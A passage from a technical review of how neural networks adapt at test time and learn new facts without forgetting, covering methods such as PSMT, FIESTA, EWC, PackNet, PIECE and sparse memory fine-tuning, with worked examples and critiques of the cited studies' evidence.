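Collapse also depends on the data and on how long adaptation lasts. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse with Tent on CIFAR10-C at the length it tested, which fits the table. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR10-C sequence 100 times, and CoTTA eventually deteriorated too in at least one setting. Stability over one sequence of 150,000 images therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will remain stable over years of use.

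### The best layers depend on the shift

A few labelled examples make it easier to find out which weights are worth changing. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned different groups of layers on small datasets from seven tasks. Training a well-chosen group matched or beat the usual fine-tuning approaches. The best group depended on the kind of shift, and for corrupted images it was the first few layers.

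The six-weight network from the first section shows why early layers can matter. Suppose a faulty sensor doubles the second input, so that (1, 2) arrives as (1, 4) and (2, 1) arrives as (2, 2). Neuron A then outputs 3 and neuron B outputs 0 in both cases, so the network outputs 6 both times instead of 4 and 8. No change to the outgoing weights can fix this, because they receive the same values from the neurons in both cases. Halving the two weights that lead from the second input restores both correct outputs.

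Without labels, choosing which layers to train is guesswork. Sahoo and colleagues first measured how much the choice matters by separately adapting each of the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18 classifier. The best block depended on the data and on the loss function used for adaptation. The table shows accuracy on the new data and the drop in accuracy on the original data.

| What they adapted | Accuracy on new data (%) | Accuracy lost on original data (points) |
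|---|---|---|
| All four blocks | 53.6 | 31.3 |
| Best block | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| Worst block | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Random block | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| Layer chosen by GALA | 59.4 | 9.3 |

Finding the best block required labels. Sahoo and colleagues also selected shifts on which the blocks behaved very differently, so these tests exaggerate the usual differences. Updating a random block still gave about the same accuracy on the new data as updating all four, and it caused much less forgetting. Restricting an update can therefore reduce forgetting even if nobody measures which weights are important.

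GALA, their selection method, looks for layers whose updates keep pointing the same way. For each layer it calculates

cos α = u·(u + T) / (|u| |u + T|),

where u is the proposed update and T is the layer's total movement so far. If a layer has moved by (3, 0) and the next update is (1, 0), the score is 1. If the update is (0, 1), the score is 0.32. GALA updates only the highest-scoring layer and skips the step if no layer scores above 0.75. It restarts the count of movement every 20 steps, so that a layer can change direction when the data do.

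On the 15-corruption sequence, GALA prevented the collapse caused by training every layer on pseudo-labels. Its error was 28.7% on CIFAR10-C and 33.7% on CIFAR100-C. Wang, Fink and colleagues got 20.4% and 35.4% by recomputing the normalisation statistics without training any weights, so GALA's choice of layers did better only on CIFAR100-C.

### Parameter-Selective Mean Teacher

Tian and Lyu's Parameter-Selective Mean Teacher (PSMT) chooses individual weights instead of layers. It keeps CoTTA's teacher and student models, and applies the selective-update claim from the first section by trying to protect a small set of crucial weights. PSMT uses Fisher information, calculated from the model's own predictions, in two places.

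The first is a penalty on the student,

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ,ₜ − θᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²,

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the previous batch, θᵢ,ₜ is its value at step t, and λ is 500. Sensitive weights pay more for moving. The formula comes from elastic weight consolidation, which holds weights near their values from an earlier task, but PSMT measures movement only from the previous step. A weight that moves by 0.001 in the same direction at each of 750 steps ends up 0.75 from where it started. The penalty terms for those steps, before multiplying by λ, add up to 0.00075F if F stays constant. A penalty measured from the starting value would have reached 0.56F. PSMT's penalty therefore slows changes to sensitive weights, but it does not hold them near their original values.

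The second is a mask on the teacher:

- mⱼ = 1 if F′ⱼ is below the ξ-quantile of F′, and 0 otherwise;
- θ′ⱼ ← mⱼθ′ⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)(δθ′ⱼ + (1 − δ)θⱼ).

Here F′ is the Fisher information on the current batch, δ is the teacher's averaging factor (CoTTA's α) and ξ is 0.03. The teacher keeps its old value where m is 1 and moves towards the student as usual where m is 0.

As printed, the mask protects the wrong weights. It freezes the 3% of weights with the lowest Fisher information and updates the other 97%, including the most sensitive. Tian and Lyu call the frozen weights "significant", but they also explain that higher Fisher values mark the more significant weights. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues follow the formula and describe PSMT as updating only the teacher weights whose sensitivity exceeds the threshold.

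The formula may be a misprint, and the published code should show which mask the experiments used. If they used the printed one, the results cannot support the claim that crucial weights need protection, because that mask left those weights free to change. The printed mask would probably also have little effect, because the weights it freezes barely influence the output on the current batch and, with an averaging factor of 0.999, each would otherwise have moved only 0.1% of the way towards the student's value at each update.

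PSMT reduced errors on all three standard datasets. The table shows average error in per cent for CoTTA, for each addition on its own, and for the full method.

| Version | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.3 | 32.7 | 62.6 |
| Mask only | 15.8 | 31.0 | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 15.0 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| Both (PSMT) | 14.8 | 30.1 | 59.9 |

The penalty alone provides 70 to 87% of the total gain. Adding the mask to it lowers the error by a further 0.2 to 0.8 points, and on the two CIFAR datasets this depends on the value of ξ:

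| Share of weights marked by the mask | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 15.0 | 30.6 |
| 1% | 15.1 | 30.3 |
| 3% | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 30.7 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 30.8 |

Only the 3% setting improves results on both datasets. Tian and Lyu identified it as the best by measuring its error on the test images, which requires labels that a deployed model doesn't have.

The penalty's benefit is more convincing, but it does not show that Fisher information picked the right weights. Penalising every weight equally would also make the student change more slowly, and might help as much. Tian and Lyu did not report that comparison, or one with a mask of randomly chosen weights. Their test of forgetting went through five corruptions three times. PSMT's average error was 11.6%, against 13.3% for CoTTA, and its error on foggy images fell from 13.4% in the first round to 10.1% in the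 third. PSMT evidently kept what it had learned about fog, but the test does not measure whether it still recognised clean images as well as before.

### Updating the sensitive weights instead

Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *FIESTA*, use Fisher information for the opposite purpose, to find the weights that should change. Their model recognises facial expressions in video. Expressions usually change gradually, so *FIESTA* smooths the model's outputs over time and trains the model to match the smoothed outputs. For each video, it treats the model's predictions on one or more frames as correct, calculates each weight's Fisher information from them, and trains only the weights with the highest values. The table gives F1 scores.

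| What they trained | Number of weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.325 |
| Scales and shifts, with Tent | 203,000 | 0.269 |
| All layers | 91.8 million | 0.300 |
| Late layers | 30.6 million | 0.330 |
| Early layers | 456,000 | 0.345 |
| Highest-Fisher 0.2% of all weights | 183,000 | 0.341 |
| Highest-Fisher 5% of the early layers | 22,000 | 0.350 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the early layers. Training all the weights in those layers raised the score by 0.020, and training only 5% of them, selected by Fisher information, added another 0.005. Honarmand and colleagues report no result for a random 5%, so the extra gain may not be due to the selection method. Tent's poor score is further evidence that training only a few weights does not prevent harm, though Tent also used a different loss.

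Averaging the Fisher scores over more frames (5, 10 or 15) made the results worse, and many versions did worse than the unadapted model. Honarmand and colleagues think that averaging blurs the differences between frames. Frames with uncertain predictions, whose pseudo-labels are most likely to be wrong, may also dominate the average. When a model gives its chosen class a probability of 0.5, the squared gradient at that class's output is 2,500 times as large as when the probability is 0.99 (0.5² compared with 0.01²).

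Other methods differ just as much in how they treat sensitive weights. The table lists FIESTA and PSMT alongside three methods that Maharana and colleagues describe.

| Method | More sensitive weights or layers | Less sensitive weights or layers |
|---|---|---|
| LAW | Larger training steps | Smaller training steps |
| FIESTA | Trained | Frozen |
| PALM | Frozen | Trained |
| PETAL | Keep their adapted values | Return to their original values |
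| PSMT's penalty | Slowed | Freer to move |
| PSMT's mask, as printed | Updated | Frozen |

Unlike the others, PALM measures a layer's sensitivity by how strongly it affects the gap between the model's predictions and a uniform guess. LAW and PSMT both use Fisher information, but LAW moves sensitive layers faster, while PSMT's penalty slows sensitive weights down. They still get similar results. In Tian and Lyu's comparison, LAW had errors of 15.8%, 31.4% and 60.5% on the three datasets, each less than 1.5 percentage points above PSMT's.

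Maharana and colleagues identify two general problems with methods that select weights at test time. Without labels, the gradients used to compute the importance scores are noisy and can cause erratic updates. The methods also add settings, such as thresholds and averaging rates, that are hard to tune on unlabelled data. A poor setting can make the model react to noise or adapt too little.

### When the training signal matters more than the weights

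CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, allows a cleaner test of what makes adaptation work. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in a shared codebase. Some train weights, some keep a memory of earlier images outside the model, and some only combine predictions for the current image.

One of the methods, TPT, freezes CLIP and trains a few tokens that it adds to the text descriptions. For each image, it normally takes one training step using many altered copies of the image, then resets the tokens. Taking 20 steps instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Adding more altered copies raised accuracy by 3.8 points with one step. Discarding the copies on which the model was least confident raised it by about 3 points.

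When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT between images, its accuracy fell below 10% within four windows of 500 images and ended near 3%. CLIP's own weights did not change, so the errors built up only in the added tokens. This is strong evidence that freezing a model does not by itself make continual adaptation safe.

The best method depended on the kind of shift. The table shows average accuracy (%) on natural shifts such as sketches, on ten datasets mostly of specialised subjects such as aircraft, and on corrupted images.

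| Method | What changes | Natural shifts | Specialised subjects | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS | A small correction for each class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of how common each class is | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | 57.5 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
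| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The last three methods all train normalisation layers, yet their accuracy on corrupted images differs by 8 points. SAR and DeYO select and weight the images they learn from more carefully. For corruptions, this selection and weighting made a much larger difference than widening the update. BATCLIP, which updates both the image and text parts of CLIP, scored 30.9%, below SAR and DeYO.

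On the specialised subjects, the five best methods trained no weights and instead used information from earlier images to adjust CLIP's predictions. Many of these subjects involve classes far from CLIP's training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stream of images reveals how such classes are distributed, which altered copies of a single image cannot do.

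## How can a deployed model learn new facts without losing old ones?

Some deployed models receive new information, such as corrected answers, documents or measurements, as well as the unlabelled inputs discussed in the previous section. Ordinary fine-tuning on such narrow material risks catastrophic forgetting. Replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones, reduces the forgetting. However, engineers may no longer have the old data, and the amount to repeat grows as the model learns more. They can also control which weights change, or by how much.

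### Slowing down the weights that old tasks need

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which later inspired the penalty in PSMT. After the network has learned an old task, EWC records each weight's value θᵢ* and its Fisher information Fᵢ on that task. Training on the new task then minimises

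L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task and λ sets how much the old task matters. Every weight can move, but each is held by a spring, and the springs are stiffer for weights with higher Fisher information.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on the old task. Moving them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss on that task by ½(9δ₁² + δ₂²), so their Fisher values are 9 and 1. The loss on the new task is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 4.

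| Training on the new task | w₁ | w₂ | Sum (should be 4) | Rise in the old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Equal penalty on both weights, λ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 3.83 | 1.5 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.05 | 0.5 |

The equal penalty uses the average Fisher value, 5, for both weights. At the same λ, EWC gets closer to solving the new task and does less than half as much damage to the old one.

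Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned several versions of a digit-reading task, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first version while learning the second. With an equal penalty on every weight, it remembered the first better but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned many versions in sequence and its errors grew only modestly. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. Those agents also stored recent experience from each game and reserved a few weights for each.

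EWC relies on over-parameterisation, but it does not need unused weights. Many settings of the weights work equally well for the old task, so one that also works for the new task is likely to be nearby. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of two very different tasks, they found that the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared weights in the layers near the output.

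### Reserving weights for each task

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, protect old tasks completely by freezing their weights:

1. Train the network on the first task, delete the smallest weights and retrain the rest.
2. Freeze the surviving weights.
3. Train the deleted weights on the next task, which also uses the frozen ones.
4. Delete the smallest of the newly trained weights, retrain the others, freeze them and repeat.

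A mask for each task records which weights to use. When the network performs the first task, it uses nothing added later, so its answers on that task cannot change.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and added three specialised tasks. The table gives error rates in per cent. Learning without Forgetting is an earlier method that trains the network to keep its old responses while it learns from new images.

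| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 56.4 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

PackNet came within about four points of separate networks on every task, and it took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for the separate networks. The small loss on ImageNet came from the initial pruning, and adding tasks did not increase it.

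The disadvantage is that capacity runs out. ImageNet took up half of the 134 million weights, and each later task took up a quarter of those still free. That left 67 million free weights after ImageNet, 50 million after the first added task and 37 million after the second. The error on cars rose from 16.0% when they were the first task added to 18.3% when they were the second and 19.9% when they were the third. If every task took up half of the free weights, 134/2ⁿ million would be left after n tasks, or only about 131,000 after ten. Smaller shares can be enough, since using a tenth of the free weights for cars, instead of all of them, raised the error only from 15.8% to 17.8%. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest task first, but that requires knowing the tasks in advance.

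PackNet also needs the task's identity to select the right mask. This is reasonable for four sets of images but awkward for thousands of facts, because a user's question does not specify which mask to use.

### Training the weights that matter to the new task

EWC needs old data to calculate the Fisher information, and few people who fine-tune a large language model have its pretraining data. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, therefore select weights using only the new task. Their method, PIECE, trains the 0.1% of weights that score highest on the new examples and freezes the rest. One version, PIECE-F, uses the empirical Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient. The other, PIECE-S, uses

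Sᵢ = |average gradient| / √(average squared gradient + ξ),

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The second score measures how consistently the examples push a weight in the same direction. If a weight's gradients on four examples are 1, 1, 1 and 1, its Fisher score is 1 and its S score is about 1. If they are 10, −10, 10 and −10, the Fisher score is 100 but the S score is zero, because the examples push the weight in opposite directions.

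The researchers trained three language models on eight tasks in sequence, including science questions, mathematics and code, with 1,000 examples of each. The table shows results averaged over three task orders. "Old" is the percentage of HumanEval programming problems the model solved on its first attempt, which tests how much it kept of what it could do before this training. "New" is the average score on the eight tasks after training on the last one.

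| What they trained | Gemma2-2B old | Gemma2-2B new | Llama3-8B old | Llama3-8B new | Qwen3-14B old | Qwen3-14B new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 44.9 |
| All weights, with EWC | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 34.7 | 58.1 | 45.0 |
| LoRA | 9.2 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 40.8 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| Normalisation layers | 20.7 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| PIECE-F | 27.8 | 37.9 | 30.7 | 41.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 |
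| PIECE-S | 30.3 | 43.1 | 34.2 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 50.9 |

Of these methods, PIECE-S did best on both measures in the two smaller models. Qwen3-14B learned more with PIECE-S than with full fine-tuning but kept no more of its programming ability. It was trained for one pass through each task's data and the smaller models for five, so much of the forgetting in the smaller models may come from the amount of training. PIECE and full fine-tuning also used the same learning rate, although full fine-tuning changed about 1,000 times as many weights. A lower rate might have reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning.

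EWC's poor results are weak evidence about whether protecting important weights works. The comparison assumed no access to pretraining data, so EWC probably had no Fisher values for the weights needed for programming. The main table also has no row for a random 0.1% of weights, so it is unclear how much the importance scores contributed.

In Llama3-8B, training 5% of the weights instead of 1% caused more forgetting and worse results on the new tasks. Wang and colleagues also checked whether a task was forgotten more when later tasks selected the same weights, and found almost no correlation (0.01 for PIECE-F and −0.04 for PIECE-S). They take this as a sign that PIECE can handle many tasks, but it also suggests that reusing selected weights did not cause the remaining forgetting.

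Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, apply a similar rule to small models of physical systems that slowly change, such as a chemical reactor or a patient whose response to insulin weakens. After each new measurement, their method finds the weights with the largest gradients, for example the top 1% or 5%, and updates only those. A Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each weight is, sets the size of the change. For a single weight, the change is the prediction error multiplied by

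K = PH / (H²P + R),

where P is the uncertainty about the weight, H is the slope of the prediction with respect to it and R is the assumed measurement noise. If P is 1, H is 2 and R is 1, K is 0.4. A prediction that is 1 too low then raises the weight by 0.4 and the prediction by 0.8.

Hammond and colleagues tested this method on four simulated systems, using networks with 41 to 9,247 weights. It was faster than fine-tuning and usually at least as accurate. The accuracy seems to come more from the Kalman filter than from the choice of weights. In the patient simulation, updating every weight with the filter gave the lowest error, and selecting a subset mainly saved time. Fine-tuning did better in one refinery simulation, where the system changed abruptly and then stayed the same. In one test, the model also adapted to a faulty sensor. The researchers wanted the model to follow the system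 as it changed, so their results do not show whether it could still predict the system's earlier behaviour.

### Is the place where a fact is found the place to edit it?

If researchers could find the weights that store a fact, they could change those and leave the rest alone. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

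1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle". In their example it is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

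For example, if restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, that would recover half of the loss. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at different layers and compared its success with the tracing results.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little other variation to explain. But the result also held for methods whose success varied more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

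Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose an output is w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0. The answer 4 is stored entirely in w₁, but raising w₂ to 3 changes the output to 7, just as raising w₁ to 7 would. Their experiments compared whole layers, not single weights, and used only short factual prompts in two fairly small models.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about removing knowledge. They used questions about invented authors so they could control where Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stored the answers. They first trained all of each model's weights on 90% of the questions. They then trained only a random tenth of the "value vectors", the weights leading out of feed-forward neurons, on the other 10%. Finally, they tried to remove the answers to that 10% by changing either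 the same vectors or a different random tenth.

Knowing the true location made no significant difference with any of four removal methods. Scores for the balance between forgetting and retention were almost the same, for example 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the wrong one. In a separate test without a known location, changing random vectors scored better than changing the vectors picked by three published methods.

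*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) found that removing facts from a model can work better when the method knows which weights store them. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on invented personal details, such as email addresses, and let each group of people's details change only its own random 5% of the weights in most layers. Existing removal methods barely targeted the right weights. With the best of them, SimNPO, a weight that stored the unwanted details had a 51.5% chance of ranking above one that did not, compared with 50% for a random ranking. A method given the true locations reached 91.5%. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details, fewer of the deleted email addresses came back with this method than with any other. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it did no better than SimNPO.

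These results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues measured what the models still revealed straight after removal, and many changes can suppress an answer. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the answers returned after more training, which is more likely if the original weights still hold them. Boglioni and colleagues had also put the details to be deleted and those to be kept in separate weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had put the unwanted answers in weights that the other answers also used. However, Boglioni and colleagues did not test their method on the wrong 15% of weights, so part of its advantage could come from changing fewer weights or from its different loss function.

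### Memory entries that few inputs use

Engineers can build a model with separate places to store facts, instead of searching for a fact's location. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward network with a large table of entries, each with a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's internal representation with the keys, selects the best matches and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The other entries don't affect the layer's output for that token.

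Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-weight model with one such layer. It had 1 million entries, and each of its four heads selected 32 of them per token. For each batch of new text, their method scores entry i as

c(i)/C × log((N + 1)/(n(i) + 1)),

where c(i) is the number of times the batch used the entry, C is the total for all entries, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n(i) is how many of those used the entry. Search engines use the same formula, known as TF-IDF, to find words typical of a document.

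Suppose a batch makes 10,000 selections and is compared with 1,000 ordinary batches. An entry selected 100 times scores 0.01 × log(1001/1001) = 0 if all the ordinary batches also used it. An entry selected 20 times scores 0.002 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.009 if nine of them used it. The method trains the values of the highest-scoring entries, usually 500, and freezes everything else.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, one fact at a time. They measured forgetting by testing the model on a different set, NaturalQuestions. The model's F1 score (here, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods.

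Part of this gap comes from the optimiser. The main comparison used AdamW, a version of Adam, for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but plain gradient steps (SGD) for the memory method. With SGD, one LoRA run raised the score on the new facts from about 0.36 to 0.58 and lowered the NaturalQuestions score from 0.14 to 0.09, a fall of about a third. The memory method still scored higher on the new facts, at more than 0.7. Lin and colleagues report that it also forgot less when every method used AdamW.

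A memory layer alone did not prevent forgetting. Training every entry that a batch used caused more forgetting than training only the top 500, without teaching the model noticeably more. Choosing 500 entries only by how often the batch used them, without considering how often ordinary text uses them, taught the model about as much as training the top 500 but caused more forgetting. This second comparison is better evidence for a selection rule than most studies provide, because both rules trained the same number of entries in the same model.

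The method normally requires a model that has had a memory layer since pretraining. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory to a finished model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by replacing the feed-forward networks in three of its layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new memory on general conversations before teaching it facts. They also tried a different score,

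p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)),

where p(i) is the entry's share of selections in the new batch and q(i) is its share of use in ordinary text. Both versions learned quickly, while full fine-tuning learned less and made the model worse at school mathematics. Neither score was better overall. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the new facts came from TriviaQA, and the new score was more stable on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Goyal and colleagues present these results only as graphs and give no figures for how much of Qwen's original ability the repair restored.

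### Why separate entries isolate changes better

Updating only a small subset of the weights in a dense network doesn't limit how many inputs the change affects. Nearly every token passes through the same matrices, so changing 0.05% of the weights can slightly alter the model's response to almost any text.

Changing 0.05% of the entries in Lin and colleagues' memory affects far fewer tokens. If every entry were equally likely to be selected, a token that used 128 entries would have about a 6% chance of using at least one of the 500 changed ones (1 − 0.9995¹²⁸). Changing entries that ordinary text rarely uses lowers that chance further. The keys stay frozen, so training also doesn't change which inputs select an entry.

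Similarly, changing the outgoing weight of neuron B in the six-weight network changes the output only for inputs that activate the neuron. A memory layer has a million such units, and each is inactive for most inputs. PackNet also turns weights on and off, but someone has to supply the task's mask, whereas a memory layer selects weights using the input itself.

Research on removing knowledge also supports storing it separately from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training and then removed it. Relearning it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model that had never seen the data, whereas relearning after an ordinary removal method took 50. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and removal methods on different models, and found less damage to other knowledge in models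 that stored it more separately from the knowledge being removed. But confining knowledge as a model first learns it generally requires training from scratch, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes, and cannot help once the knowledge has spread through a pretrained model. For those models, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) favours adding a separate module for each removal request over searching for the right weights, because the modules stay independent.

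Separation also limits what an update can achieve. The model can use a new fact to answer a question only if it selects some of the changed entries when processing that question. Lin and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 entries, and that training as few as 25 was enough for some questions. They tested only facts, whereas a better way of reasoning or programming would have to affect many kinds of input.
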